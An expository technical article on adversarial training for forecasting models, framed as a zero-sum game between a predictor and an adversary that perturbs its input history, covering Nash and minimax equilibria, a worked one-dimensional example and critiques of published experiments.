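# Adversarial Training as a Zero-Sum Game Between a Predictor and an Adversary That Perturbs Its History

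## The game between a predictor and an adversary that alters its history

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model to inputs that an adversary has altered to make the model fail. The method is best known from image classification but also applies to forecasting, where the model is a predictor that reads a history (a window of past measurements) and forecasts what comes next. During training, the adversary alters the history to maximize the loss from the forecast or from decisions based on it, while the predictor adjusts to minimize that loss. The game is zero-sum because the adversary gains whatever the predictor loses. The adversary is often a second neural network. It need not correspond to a real attacker and can instead stand in for sensor noise, outliers and conditions that the training data did not cover.

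Researchers disagree about what training should aim for. Some look for a local Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by slightly changing its own strategy. Others assume the predictor commits first, let both players randomise, or abandon equilibrium and bound the worst-case error. The disagreement persists because it is unclear whether training reaches an equilibrium, whether anyone can verify one when both players are neural networks, and what an equilibrium would guarantee.

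Forecasting models can be fragile enough to justify training them against an adversary. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, attacked two published models that predict a vehicle's path from its recent track. On recordings from German roundabouts, the model Trajectron++ missed the true path by an average of 0.116 metres when given the real history and 4.989 metres under an attack with a perturbation limit of 0.25 metres. The other model, ADAPT, had a larger average error on the real history (0.537 metres), but the attack raised it only to 0.655. On data from a driving simulator, the attacks harmed ADAPT more than Trajectron++ at every attack size, so accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to fragility. The researchers perturbed the vehicle's control inputs, which kept each altered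 track within what a car could physically drive.

### The order of play and the game cost

*Robust Forecasting for Robotic Control* (Agarwal, Fridovich-Keil and Chinchali, 2022) applies its version of the game to a self-driving car that must forecast whether a car in the neighbouring lane is about to move in front of it. The adversary receives the true history s and alters it to s′. The predictor sees only s′ and outputs a forecast ŷ. The car's controller treats the forecast as correct and computes a plan û for steering and braking. The true future y then determines how well û performs. In this lane-change test, the adversary can alter only the other car's track, not the self-driving car's record of its own motion.

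This sequence of events is separate from the order in which the players choose their strategies. In every round the adversary produces its output before the predictor does, because the predictor takes that output as input. But the predictor may still choose its strategy first, with the adversary then looking for the perturbations that hurt that strategy most.

The predictor minimises, and the adversary maximises, a single number, the game cost J. For one history and the future that followed it,

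J = [C(û, y) − C(u, y)] + λ_f ‖ŷ − y‖² − λ_a ‖s′ − s‖²

and training works with the average of J over the data. Here C(û, y) is the cost of carrying out the plan û when the future turns out to be y, and u is the plan that the controller would have made had it known y in advance.

The bracket is the extra control cost that results from planning on a forecast instead of the truth. It is there because errors of equal size can have very different consequences. A one-metre error in a distant car's forecast position may not change the plan, while a half-metre error at the lane marking can cause an emergency stop.

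The forecast error ‖ŷ − y‖² is the squared distance between forecast and future, and λ_f sets its weight relative to the control cost. If λ_f were zero, the predictor could output any forecast, however inaccurate, that led the controller to a good plan. The game compares the forecast with the future that followed the true history, although the predictor is given an altered one. If the alteration is large, the real future may be impossible for a car with the altered track, and a large error is then hardly evidence of a poor predictor. Schumann and colleagues criticize earlier work on attacks for this reason, and they constrain their own attacks to address it.

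The last term, the squared size of the perturbation times λ_a, carries a minus sign, so it lowers J and penalizes the adversary for large perturbations. A larger λ_a makes the adversary weaker. The predictor can't affect this term, because the perturbation depends only on the true history and the adversary. A low J therefore need not mean a low forecast error, since J may be low only because the penalty is large.

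Many attack studies restrain the adversary with a hard limit on the perturbation, such as the 0.25 metres above, instead of a penalty. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, use neither and instead limit how detectable the attack can be. In one of their examples, the predictor forecasts a single customer's electricity consumption 12 hours ahead from the past 84 hours. The adversary adds a signal to the meter readings, and a detector compares the readings it receives with earlier forecasts of them. Any attack is allowed as long as it does not set off the alarm more often than clean data does. They argue that real attackers worry about detection, not an arbitrary energy budget. They also point out that a detection limit can allow very large perturbations if the model's structure lets the signal build up inside it without showing in the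 detector's reading.

That argument is persuasive for a malicious attacker, but less so when the adversary represents noise or unfamiliar traffic, which do not try to evade anything. In those cases a penalty on size is more natural, although someone still has to choose λ_a, and the example at the end of this section shows how much depends on its value.

### Why the players choose network weights

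The predictor needs a rule that turns any history into a forecast, because a single forecast applies to only one history and the car will encounter histories that nobody has recorded. A neural network is such a rule, and its weights θ determine it completely. The adversary's strategy is also a rule, with weights φ, that turns true histories into altered ones. Each player chooses one set of weights to use for every history, so the game cost is a function J(θ, φ) of the two sets.

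Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, trained an attack network of this kind against image classifiers. The network took a clean image and returned a perturbed one. Schumann and colleagues, and Anand and Pappas, instead search for a new perturbation for each history by taking repeated gradient steps. This search is slower than an attack network, which produces its perturbation in one pass, but it can tailor the attack to each history. An attack network can produce only perturbations that its architecture can represent, so a predictor that withstands the network may still fail against a search on individual histories.

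Squared error is convex in the forecast, so any local minimum is a global minimum, but it is generally not convex in the weights of a neural network. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) draws the same distinction for a wider class of games. In these games, the cost is convex for the minimising player and concave (so any local maximum is a global maximum) for the maximising player when it is expressed in terms of the functions or distributions that the networks represent, but it loses both properties when expressed in terms of the weights. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) uses this hidden structure to prove that training can reach an equilibrium in some of these games.

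Their result does not transfer directly to the game over histories. They assume that the outputs of the two networks interact through a bilinear term, which is linear in each output when the other is fixed. Here the adversary's output is the predictor's input, so it passes through all the predictor's layers before it affects the cost. J can therefore fail to be concave in the altered history, even without considering how that history depends on the adversary's weights.

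### Value, equilibria and stationary points

The minimax problem is

min over θ, max over φ, of J(θ, φ).

The predictor first chooses the θ that minimizes the most damage the adversary can do with any φ. If the adversary instead chooses φ first and the predictor replies, the resulting damage can't be higher, because the predictor knows φ when it chooses θ. If both orders give the same damage, that amount is the value of the game.

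A pair (θ₀, φ₀) is a global Nash equilibrium, or saddle point, if

J(θ₀, φ) ≤ J(θ₀, φ₀) ≤ J(θ, φ₀) for all θ and φ.

On the left, the adversary cannot raise the cost while the predictor stays at θ₀, and on the right, the predictor cannot lower it while the adversary stays at φ₀. Gidel and colleagues explain that when a saddle point exists, it does not matter who chooses first, and J(θ₀, φ₀) is the value. They also recall that a saddle point exists if J is convex in the minimiser's choice and concave in the maximiser's, and both sets of choices are convex and compact (closed and bounded, for lists of weights). Maurice Sion proved this in 1958 by extending a theorem of John von Neumann.

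The Nash gap measures how far a given pair (θ₀, φ₀) is from a saddle point. It is the highest J that the adversary could reach against θ₀ minus the lowest J that the predictor could reach against φ₀, which equals the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best response. The gap is zero exactly when the pair is a saddle point, and Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis use it to measure training progress.

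With neural networks, none of the classical conditions holds, and finding a global equilibrium is in general computationally intractable, so researchers also study a weaker notion. Ratliff, Burden and Sastry (2014), in *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, call a pair (θ₀, φ₀) a local Nash equilibrium if the same inequalities hold for all θ in some neighbourhood of θ₀ and all φ in some neighbourhood of φ₀. At such a pair, neither player can gain by slightly changing its own weights, though one might gain a lot from a large change.

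The local notion is attractive because it can largely be checked using derivatives at a single point. The gradient of J lists its slopes with respect to each weight and points in the direction in which J rises fastest. The Hessian is the square table of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of J, or how those slopes change as the weights move.

At any local Nash equilibrium the gradient is zero for both players:

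∂J/∂θ = 0 and ∂J/∂φ = 0.

A pair with this property is a stationary point. The curvature must also have the right sign for each player:

∂²J/∂θ² ⪰ 0 and ∂²J/∂φ² ⪯ 0.

The symbols mean that the predictor's block of the Hessian is positive semidefinite, so J does not curve downwards in any direction the predictor can move. The adversary's block is negative semidefinite, so J does not curve upwards in any direction the adversary can move. The mixed derivatives, taken once in θ and once in φ, do not appear because the definition of an equilibrium considers only changes that one player makes alone.

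These conditions are necessary and not sufficient, since where the curvature is exactly zero the second derivatives leave the matter open. If both players' curvatures are strict,

∂²J/∂θ² ≻ 0 and ∂²J/∂φ² ≺ 0,

then a stationary point is certainly a local Nash equilibrium, and a strict one: either player would do worse by any small move. Ratliff and colleagues proved this for games in general. Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games*, give the zero-sum form above and stress that outside the convex-concave case many stationary points are not equilibria at all.

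Some games have no equilibrium of either kind unless the players randomise. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2020) gives the example sin(x + y), where one player chooses x to minimise the function and the other chooses y to maximise it. The second derivatives in x and y both equal −sin(x + y), so at every stationary point they are both +1 or both −1. An equilibrium would need the minimiser's second derivative to be at least zero and the maximiser's to be at most zero, so no stationary point is an equilibrium. The order of choice matters as much as possible, because the player who chooses second can set x + y to any value. The outcome is 1 if the maximiser chooses second and −1 if the minimiser does.

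### A one-dimensional game

The following game is an illustration and does not come from the literature. It has one weight for each player and no controller, and it is small enough to solve by hand.

The history is a single number s with mean zero and variance 1. The future is 0.9s plus independent noise of mean zero and variance n. The predictor multiplies whatever it reads by a weight w. The adversary turns s into (1 + v)s, so that v = 0 leaves the history alone, v = 1 doubles it, and v = −1 erases it, in the sense that the predictor reads zero whatever happened. The forecast is then w(1 + v)s, and it misses the future by (0.9 − w(1 + v))s plus the noise. Squaring and averaging gives (0.9 − w(1 + v))² + n. The perturbation is vs, with average square v². With a perturbation penalty λ, the game cost is

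J(w, v) = (0.9 − w(1 + v))² + n − λv².

Its derivatives are

∂J/∂w = −2(1 + v)(0.9 − w(1 + v))

∂J/∂v = −2w(0.9 − w(1 + v)) − 2λv

∂²J/∂w² = 2(1 + v)²

∂²J/∂v² = 2w² − 2λ.

The slope in w is zero when w(1 + v) = 0.9 or v = −1. In the first case, the slope in v is −2λv, which is zero only at v = 0, so w = 0.9. In the second case, the slope in v is −1.8w + 2λ, which is zero only at w = λ/0.9. So for every positive λ there are two stationary points, one where the adversary leaves the history unchanged and one where it erases it. Their curvatures determine which can be an equilibrium.

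| λ | Stationary point (w, v) | ∂²J/∂w² | ∂²J/∂v² | J | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0) | 2 | −0.38 | n | global saddle point |
| 1 | (1.111, −1) | 0 | +0.47 | n − 0.19 | not an equilibrium |
| 0.5 | (0.9, 0) | 2 | +0.62 | n | not an equilibrium |
| 0.5 | (0.556, −1) | 0 | −0.38 | n + 0.31 | global saddle point |

Take λ = 1. At (0.9, 0) both curvatures have the strict signs, so the point is a local Nash equilibrium. To see that it is a global one, hold each player fixed in turn:

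J(w, 0) = (0.9 − w)² + n ≥ n

J(0.9, v) = 0.81v² + n − v² = n − 0.19v² ≤ n.

At this point, neither player can gain by any move, large or small, and the value of the game is n, the variance of the noise. The adversary could harm the predictor, but the penalty would outweigh the gain. Away from this point, the Nash gap is positive. For example, at (0.5, 0) the cost is n + 0.16. The predictor could lower it to n by moving to w = 0.9, and the adversary could raise it to about n + 0.213 by moving to v = −0.267, so the gap is about 0.213.

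Now halve the penalty. The pair (0.9, 0) is still stationary, and w = 0.9 is still the best weight on clean data, but the adversary's second derivative is now 1.62 − 1 = +0.62. Along the adversary's direction the cost is

J(0.9, v) = 0.81v² + n − 0.5v² = n + 0.31v²,

which grows without limit as v moves away from zero on either side. The adversary sits at the bottom of a valley when it ought to be on top of a hill.

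The equilibrium has moved to (0.556, −1), where w is exactly 5/9. With the history erased the predictor's weight makes no difference:

J(w, −1) = 0.81 + n − 0.5 = 0.31 + n for every w.

For the adversary's side, write r for 1 + v. The squared error at w = 5/9 is 0.81 − r + 0.309r², plus n, and the penalty is 0.5(r − 1)² = 0.5r² − r + 0.5. When one subtracts the penalty the terms in r cancel, and what remains is

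J(5/9, v) = 0.31 + n − 0.191(1 + v)² ≤ 0.31 + n.

So this is also a global saddle point, with value 0.31 + n. The value is the same if the adversary chooses first. For any v other than −1, the predictor can undo the rescaling by setting w = 0.9/(1 + v), which reduces the objective to n − 0.5v², at most n. The adversary therefore does best by choosing v = −1, which erases the history completely. The predictor cannot undo this, and the objective is 0.31 + n.

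The strict derivative test would have missed this equilibrium because the predictor's second derivative there is zero. The point satisfies the necessary conditions but not the sufficient ones, so confirming that it is an equilibrium requires algebra over all values of w and v. The predictor is reading zeros, so it does equally well with any weight. But at any weight other than 5/9, the adversary could do better by moving away from v = −1, and the pair would no longer be an equilibrium.

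The solution changes at λ = 0.81, the square of 0.9. Above this threshold, the adversary leaves the history alone and the value is n; below it, the adversary erases the history and the value is n + 0.81 − λ, where the subtracted λ is the adversary's penalty. At λ = 0.5, the forecast error at the saddle point is 0.81 + n, as bad as forecasting zero every time. The value is lower, at 0.31 + n, only because it subtracts the penalty of 0.5. On an unaltered history, the weight 5/9 gives an error of about 0.119 + n, compared with n for the weight 0.9.

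## The case for training to a local Nash equilibrium

In the one-dimensional game, a page of algebra covers every weight that either player could choose, but nobody can do the same for two neural networks. *Robust Forecasting for Robotic Control* argues that because J is not convex in the weights, gradient training can reach at best a local Nash equilibrium, so it aims for one. Each player can look for such a point by following the gradient of J, and the derivative conditions then offer a way to test it. According to the paper, training against an adversary should also help because an adversary trying to raise the cost should expose the predictor to cases that random noise does not produce.

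### Where the local concept comes from

The concept of a local Nash equilibrium goes back to Ratliff and colleagues, whose applications were buildings, transport and power networks. They considered only small moves because decision-makers often improve on their current choice without searching through all the alternatives, and because the sets of possible choices in engineering are often not convex. Without convexity, confirming a global equilibrium means checking an inequality over a whole region, which they regarded as generally intractable. A local equilibrium suits gradient training, which also moves in small steps from the current weights.

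Ratliff and colleagues also worked out when an equilibrium survives small changes in the players' costs. A predictor needs this property because J is an average over a finite set of recorded histories, and a slightly different set would give a slightly different J. In their example of equilibria that do not survive, Betty and Sue heat adjoining rooms. Each does best by matching the other's setting, so every pair of equal settings is an equilibrium. If we add ε times Betty's setting to her cost, for any positive ε, however small, she prefers a setting ε below Sue's, while Sue still wants to match her. No pair of settings satisfies both, so no equilibrium remains.

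That game is not zero-sum, and zero-sum games are better behaved. Suppose a stationary point passes the strict derivative test. Write A for the predictor's block of the Hessian and −D for the adversary's, so that A and D are both positive definite, and write B for the mixed derivatives. The equilibrium survives small changes in J if the matrix

M = [ A, B ; −Bᵀ, D ]

is invertible. For any combined move (a, b) by the two players, the mixed terms contribute aᵀBb − bᵀBᵀa, which is zero, and what remains is aᵀAa + bᵀDb. This is positive for every move other than no move at all, so M is invertible. A small, smooth change in J therefore shifts the equilibrium slightly and does not destroy it. Gupta and colleagues add that every such equilibrium attracts gradient descent-ascent that starts close enough to it, although some points that are not equilibria do so too.

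*On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) recalls that smooth games with an equilibrium that fails the strict test form a set of measure zero, so a game drawn at random would almost certainly not have one. This offers little assurance about the game between a predictor and an adversary, which isn't drawn at random and in which the adversary can make the predictor's weights irrelevant. In the one-dimensional game, every penalty between 0 and 0.81 leads to an equilibrium where the adversary erases the history and the predictor's curvature is zero. Subtracting a tiny multiple of w² from J makes that curvature negative, and the equilibrium disappears. Adding a tiny multiple, as engineers often do to keep weights small, makes the equilibrium strict.

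### Why random noise is a weak opponent

Adding random noise to the histories during training is a simple way to prepare a predictor for bad measurements. An adversary can shift the forecast much further with a perturbation of the same size. If the forecast is a weighted sum of 25 past measurements with weights w, independent noise of standard deviation σ in each measurement shifts it with a standard deviation of only σ‖w‖, because many of the errors cancel. The noise vector has a typical length of σ√25 = 5σ. A perturbation of that length pointing along w shifts the forecast by 5σ‖w‖, which is five times as far and adds 25 times as much squared error, for the same penalty. With 100 measurements, the adversary's shift would be ten times as large as the noise's.

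The same calculation supports an objection. If independent noise almost never takes the harmful direction in training, it almost never does on the road either, and a predictor that guards against it may give up accuracy for little benefit. The best answer is that real disturbances are often correlated. A miscalibrated sensor shifts every measurement the same way, and faster traffic changes the shape of the whole history, so the errors need not cancel. Whether the adversary's perturbations resemble these disturbances is an empirical question, so the experiments below test on unfamiliar conditions as well as on attacks.

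Unlike noise, the adversary also has a goal. *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (Agarwal and Chinchali, 2023) makes a related point about robots that steer by camera. Common training methods alter images at random or attack the vision model in isolation, and the altered pixels are often harmless. Agarwal and Chinchali instead look for scenes that raise the control cost. The lane-change study applies the same idea to measured histories and formulates the problem as a game, which its researchers say the camera work does not do.

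### How the training works

The researchers first train the predictor alone on unaltered histories, so it already forecasts reasonably well when the game begins. They then add the adversary network and alternate between the players, changing θ to lower J in one step and φ to raise it in the next. They update both networks with Adam, a form of gradient descent that sets a separate step size for each weight from a running record of its past gradients.

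Each step needs the gradient of J, part of which must pass through the car's controller because the forecast affects the control cost only through the plan. This model predictive controller uses a model of the car's motion to compute the lowest-cost sequence of actions over a short horizon, carries out the first action, takes new measurements and plans again. The plan û is therefore the solution of an optimisation problem with the forecast ŷ as one of its inputs.

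If that problem is convex, which requires a linear model of the motion and convex costs and limits, its solution satisfies a known set of equations. Differentiating those equations shows how û changes with ŷ, without retracing the solver's steps. The researchers do this with CVXPYLAYERS, a library that turns a convex optimisation problem into a neural network layer.

Suppose the layer computes a single action a between −1 and 1 that minimises (a − ŷ)² + a², where the second term penalises effort. When ŷ is between −2 and 2, the solution is a = ŷ/2, so the derivative of the action with respect to the forecast is 1/2. Once ŷ exceeds 2, the action stays at its limit of 1 and the derivative drops to zero. Similarly, a car that is already braking as hard as it can cannot brake harder when the forecast gets slightly worse. At such moments the control cost gives neither player a gradient, but the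 forecast error, weighted by λ_f, still gives both of them one.

For one history, the gradients are as follows. Let g list how fast the cost rises with each number in the forecast:

g = (∂û/∂ŷ)ᵀ ∂C/∂û + 2λ_f (ŷ − y).

The cost C(u, y) of the plan made with full knowledge of the future does not depend on either player's weights, so it drops out. Then

∂J/∂θ = (∂ŷ/∂θ)ᵀ g

∂J/∂φ = (∂s′/∂φ)ᵀ [ (∂ŷ/∂s′)ᵀ g − 2λ_a (s′ − s) ].

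Both players use the same g. The predictor uses it to correct the forecast. The adversary passes it back through the predictor to find which changes to the history would increase the forecast's loss, then subtracts the penalty for making those changes.

After training, the researchers check the derivative conditions for a local Nash equilibrium, though whether this check is sound for neural networks is a separate question. They report that training converged after about 500 iterations in their synthetic experiment and about 2,000 in the lane-change experiment. From this they conclude that gradient methods can find a local Nash equilibrium of the game.

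### The two experiments

For the synthetic experiment, the researchers generated series from an ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) process, a standard statistical model in which each change in a series depends linearly on earlier changes and earlier random shocks. The predictor read 25 steps and forecast the next 25. It trained on 4,000 series with a noise level of 0.01, and the researchers raised the level to 0.05 to create out-of-distribution data.

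The lane-change experiment used real driving data, with 500 cases for training and 100 for testing. Cases above 35 metres per second (126 kilometres per hour) counted as out-of-distribution.

The researchers compared their training scheme with three baselines, one of which added random noise of unit variance to the histories. Out of distribution, the predictor trained in the game performed 50.81% better than this baseline on the synthetic series and 30.14% better on the lane changes. (The abstract describes the second figure as an improvement over "baselines", but the comparison is with random noise.) On ordinary test data, the game-trained predictor did slightly worse than two of the baselines.

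That pattern fits the argument that training against a purposeful adversary protects a predictor in bad conditions but makes it perform somewhat worse in good ones. The lane-change result is the more interesting of the two, because it suggests that the training carried over to higher speed, a kind of change that the adversary had not made to anyone's record. It is also less certain, because with so few cases, a few unusual manoeuvres can account for much of an average difference.

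The size of both gains depends on how good the random-noise baseline was. Noise of unit variance is large compared with noise levels of 0.01 and 0.05. If the series varied little, it would have obscured them, and less noise might have produced a stronger baseline. A fair comparison would tune the noise as carefully as the penalty on the adversary, since both determine how hard the training is.

The researchers caution that training converges slowly and that the result is sensitive to the two weights in the game cost, λ_f and λ_a. The sensitivity is the more serious problem. In the one-dimensional game, algebra gave the exact penalty at which the solution changes, but someone training a real predictor has no such formula and must choose the weights by trial. If they use ordinary data, they will tend to favour a weak adversary, because robust training reduces accuracy on that data. They could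 use the out-of-distribution cases instead, but then those cases would no longer test how the predictor copes with conditions it was not prepared for.

### Missing comparisons

None of the baselines used standard adversarial training, which searches for a new perturbation of each history instead of using an attack network. The main gains are therefore evidence that training against an adversary works better than training with random noise, but they give no reason to prefer a second network, or an equilibrium between two networks, to standard adversarial training.

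Later work shows that such a baseline is practical for forecasting. Anand and Pappas train a predictor on clean data, attack it within their detection limit, and fine-tune it on the altered histories with the true futures as targets. This lowered the mean absolute error under attack by up to 10%. The figure is not comparable with the 50.81% above because the data, attacks and reference predictor differ.

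*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) comes closer to the lane-change setting, since its predictor also serves a planner. The predictor is a world model, a network that forecasts how an action will change a situation. For each state and action in a batch of training data, the method looks for the small changes that most increase the prediction error, and clips every entry of the change to a fixed radius. The researchers chose a procedure that can generate these adversarial examples across entire large datasets. The examples prepare the model for situations that the training data does not cover, which a planner can reach when it searches for good actions by gradient steps. This purpose differs from protecting the model against bad measurements.

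The synthetic experiment tested the predictor under attack, but only against the final adversary from training. The predictor had already adapted to that adversary's perturbations, so a low cost against them is weak evidence of robustness. The one-dimensional game with λ = 0.5 shows how misleading this test can be. Training stops if it reaches the stationary point (0.9, 0), and a test against the adversary at that point gives a cost of n, which makes the predictor look robust. But a new adversary that starts at any other v can raise the cost without limit.

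A stronger test would freeze the predictor and train new adversaries against it from several starting points, or search for the worst perturbation of each history separately. Even a new attack can make the predictor look more robust than it is if the attack is weak. Anand and Pappas found that gradient-free attacks caused at least 33% more error than gradient attacks with a small step size.

The experiments also don't separate the benefit of reaching an equilibrium from the benefit of training against an adversary. If stopping the lane-change training after 1,000 iterations, well before the reported convergence, produced a predictor that did equally well above 35 metres per second, the equilibrium would matter only as a stopping rule. To justify training to a local Nash equilibrium, predictors at an equilibrium would have to do better than similar predictors that trained for a while against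 a strong adversary without reaching one.

### Work since 2022

*Robust Forecasting for Robotic Control* was an oral presentation at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022 and appeared at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation in 2023. Later researchers have changed the game in several ways. Gupta and colleagues, who include David Fridovich-Keil from the lane-change work, keep the goal of a local Nash equilibrium but warn that algorithms meant to find one often end at other stationary points. They propose a second-order method to avoid this.

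*A Game-Theoretic Framework for Joint Forecasting and Planning* (2023) turns the roles around. The forecaster becomes the adversary, and the planner learns to stay safe whatever the forecaster predicts. Training starts from an ordinary forecaster and an ordinary planner and updates both by gradient steps in every round. The paper also promises more than a local solution. The cost is linear in each player's probability distribution when the other's is fixed, and in such a game two players who follow a no-regret strategy come close to a global equilibrium. (A no-regret strategy is one whose average result approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.)

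This limits the claim that a local equilibrium is the best anyone can guarantee. The claim is about players who each choose one set of network weights, and it may not hold for players who choose freely among distributions. But the planner and forecaster in the 2023 method are also networks, and the cost function is not generally linear in their weights. The method's guarantee therefore depends on gradient steps in the weights behaving like a no-regret strategy over distributions. Linearity in the distributions alone does not establish that they do.

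Anand and Pappas (2026) study a problem closer to the original. They keep the adversary that alters the history, but instead of seeking a Nash equilibrium, they have the predictor commit to a model first and the adversary respond to it.

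## The case for treating the predictor as the first mover

An engineer who installs a forecasting model in a car or a power grid has to fix its weights before anything corrupts the measurements, and the weights stay fixed at least until the next update. On this view, training should find the predictor with the smallest worst-case loss, because the engineer cannot switch to weights that might do better against a particular perturbation once it occurs.

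Jin and colleagues make this argument for machine learning in general. Nash equilibrium applies to simultaneous games, in which neither player sees the other's choice before making its own. Adversarial training is sequential, because one player picks a model and the other then picks the noise that most harms that model.

### Leader and follower

Game theorists call this a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game. The leader commits to a strategy, the follower sees it and makes its best response, and the leader chooses with that response in mind. Here the predictor leads, so it should minimise its worst-case cost

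R(θ) = max over φ of J(θ, φ).

A pair (θ₀, φ₀) is a global minimax point if θ₀ minimises R and φ₀ is the adversary's best response to θ₀. Such a pair always exists if J is continuous and both sets of weights are compact, whereas a Nash equilibrium may not. Every Nash equilibrium is also a global minimax point, so aiming for the lowest worst case loses nothing when an equilibrium exists.

The game sin(x + y) has global minimax points but no local Nash equilibrium. The maximiser chooses second and can always raise sin(x + y) to 1, so the worst case R(x) is 1 for every x, and every pair with x + y = π/2 is a global minimax point. These solutions are of little use, because the minimiser has no reason to prefer one x to another.

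The one-dimensional game with λ = 0.5 is more informative. For a fixed weight w, the cost as a function of v is

J(w, v) = n + (0.9 − w)² − 2w(0.9 − w)v − (0.5 − w²)v².

If w² is below 0.5, this is a downward parabola in v. Its peak is at v = −2w(0.9 − w)/(1 − 2w²), and its height there is

R(w) = n + (0.9 − w)²/(1 − 2w²).

If w² is 0.5 or more, the adversary can raise the cost without limit. This rules out w = 0.9, the best weight on clean data. Below that limit, the slope of R is

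R′(w) = 2(0.9 − w)(1.8w − 1)/(1 − 2w²)²,

which is negative when w is below 5/9 and positive above it. The minimum is therefore at w = 5/9, where the adversary's best response is v = −1 and the cost is n + 0.31. This is the saddle point already found.

Away from the saddle point, the Nash gap can be much larger than the amount by which the worst case exceeds its minimum. At w = 0.5 the worst case is n + 0.32, only 0.01 above the minimum, and the adversary reaches it at v = −0.8. Against this v, the predictor could reduce the value to n − 0.32 by switching to w = 4.5, so the Nash gap is 0.64. But a deployed predictor can't make that switch, and its worst case at w = 4.5 would be infinite. The 0.01 is therefore the relevant figure for deciding whether to install the predictor, rather than the Nash gap.

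### Local minimax points

Finding a global minimax point is NP-hard in general, so Jin and colleagues define a local version. A pair (θ₀, φ₀) is a local minimax point if there is a radius r₀ > 0 and a function h, with h(r) shrinking to zero as r does, such that for every r up to r₀

J(θ₀, φ) ≤ J(θ₀, φ₀) ≤ max over φ′ within h(r) of φ₀ of J(θ, φ′)

for all θ within r of θ₀ and all φ within r of φ₀. The left-hand inequality is the same as for a local Nash equilibrium. On the right, the adversary may now adjust its weights after the predictor moves. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) describes the minimising player at such a point as doing robust optimisation on an infinitesimal scale.

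The derivative test changes accordingly. As before, let A be the predictor's block of the Hessian, −D the adversary's, and B the mixed derivatives. A stationary point is certainly a local minimax point if

D ≻ 0 and A + B D⁻¹ Bᵀ ≻ 0.

The added term B D⁻¹ Bᵀ accounts for the adversary's reply to the predictor's move. It is never negative, so this test is easier to pass than the strict test for a local Nash equilibrium, which needs A ≻ 0. Jin and colleagues prove that every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, and they illustrate the difference with −x² + 5xy − y². At (0, 0) the cost's curvature in x is −2, so the minimiser could gain by moving if y stayed fixed. But when the minimiser moves x, the maximiser's best reply is y = 2.5x, which raises the cost to 5.25x², so the minimiser does best to stay at zero.

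Local minimax points may not exist, and Jin and colleagues show that a global minimax point may be neither a local minimax point nor even stationary. For example, suppose a sensor's true reading and the future value are both 0. The predictor forecasts the future value by adding a correction b to the reading it receives, and the adversary may report any s′ between −1 and 1 without penalty. The loss is (s′ + b)², so the worst case is (1 + |b|)². The best correction is b = 0, where the reports 1 and −1 give the same loss. But with s′ = 1 the slope in b is 2, so a search for points with zero gradient would miss the best predictor.

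### Searching for the worst perturbation

Standard adversarial training already treats the model as the first mover. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set out the form that later work built on, which minimises the average, over the data, of the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. For each input, an inner search starts at a random nearby point and takes several gradient steps that raise the loss, returning to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. The model then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed inputs with their correct labels.

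The quality of the inner search made a large difference. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, a network trained against a one-step attack classified 95.1% of images correctly under that attack but 0.0% under a seven-step attack. A network of the same design trained against the seven-step attack scored 50.0% under that attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step one.

The method needs a reason to ignore how the worst perturbation changes as the model changes. John Danskin's theorem from the 1960s supplies one. Let g(θ, s′) be the loss on one altered history and let S be the set of histories the adversary may substitute. If S is compact and the gradient of g in θ is continuous in both θ and s′, the slope of the worst case R in any direction d is

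R′(θ; d) = max over the worst s′ in S of dᵀ ∇θ g(θ, s′).

If there is only one worst history, the gradient of R is the gradient of g with that history held fixed. The trainer can find the worst history, treat it as ordinary data and take the usual gradient step.

The condition that s′ be a true maximiser matters because the slope at a near-maximiser can have the wrong sign. In the one-dimensional game with λ = 0.5, take w = 0.6. The adversary's best response is v = −1.286, which gives a cost of n + 0.321. With v fixed at that value, the slope in w is +0.612, so the predictor should lower w towards 5/9. Now suppose the search stops early, at v = −0.9. The cost there is n + 0.301, only about 0.02 short of the worst case, but the slope is −0.168. The predictor therefore raises w, towards the weights where its worst case is infinite.

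A search can also stop at a point where the predictor's gradient is zero. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang et al., 2023) gives an example of a one-weight network for which the unaltered input is a stationary point of the loss but not its maximum. If the search settles there, training stops even though a damaging perturbation exists.

Jin and colleagues give a more reassuring result for smooth costs. If every inner search comes within ε of the maximum, gradient descent on the predictor approaches a point where a smoothed version of R has a squared gradient of at most 4ℓε on average, where ℓ limits how quickly the gradients of J can change. A slightly inexact search can send individual steps in the wrong direction, but the final error is bounded. The result guarantees only a nearly stationary point of the worst-case cost, which may not be its minimum.

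Applying the result requires knowing ε, which nobody knows for a neural network. Mądry and colleagues offer indirect evidence. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They acknowledge that isolated maxima with much higher loss could still exist. Methods that bound the worst case from above avoid this uncertainty because they do not rely on a search.

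Even an exact search does not guarantee progress when several perturbations are equally bad. Mądry and colleagues inferred from Danskin's theorem that a step against the gradient at any one maximiser lowers the worst case. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which such a step can raise it, whatever the learning rate. The same can happen with the toy sensor. At b = 0, a search that returns s′ = 1 gives a slope of 2, so the predictor lowers b. The adversary then reports −1 and the worst case rises above 1, however small the step was. Mądry and colleagues had proved only that the worst case rises along the gradient, and at a kink such as b = 0 it can rise in the opposite direction too.

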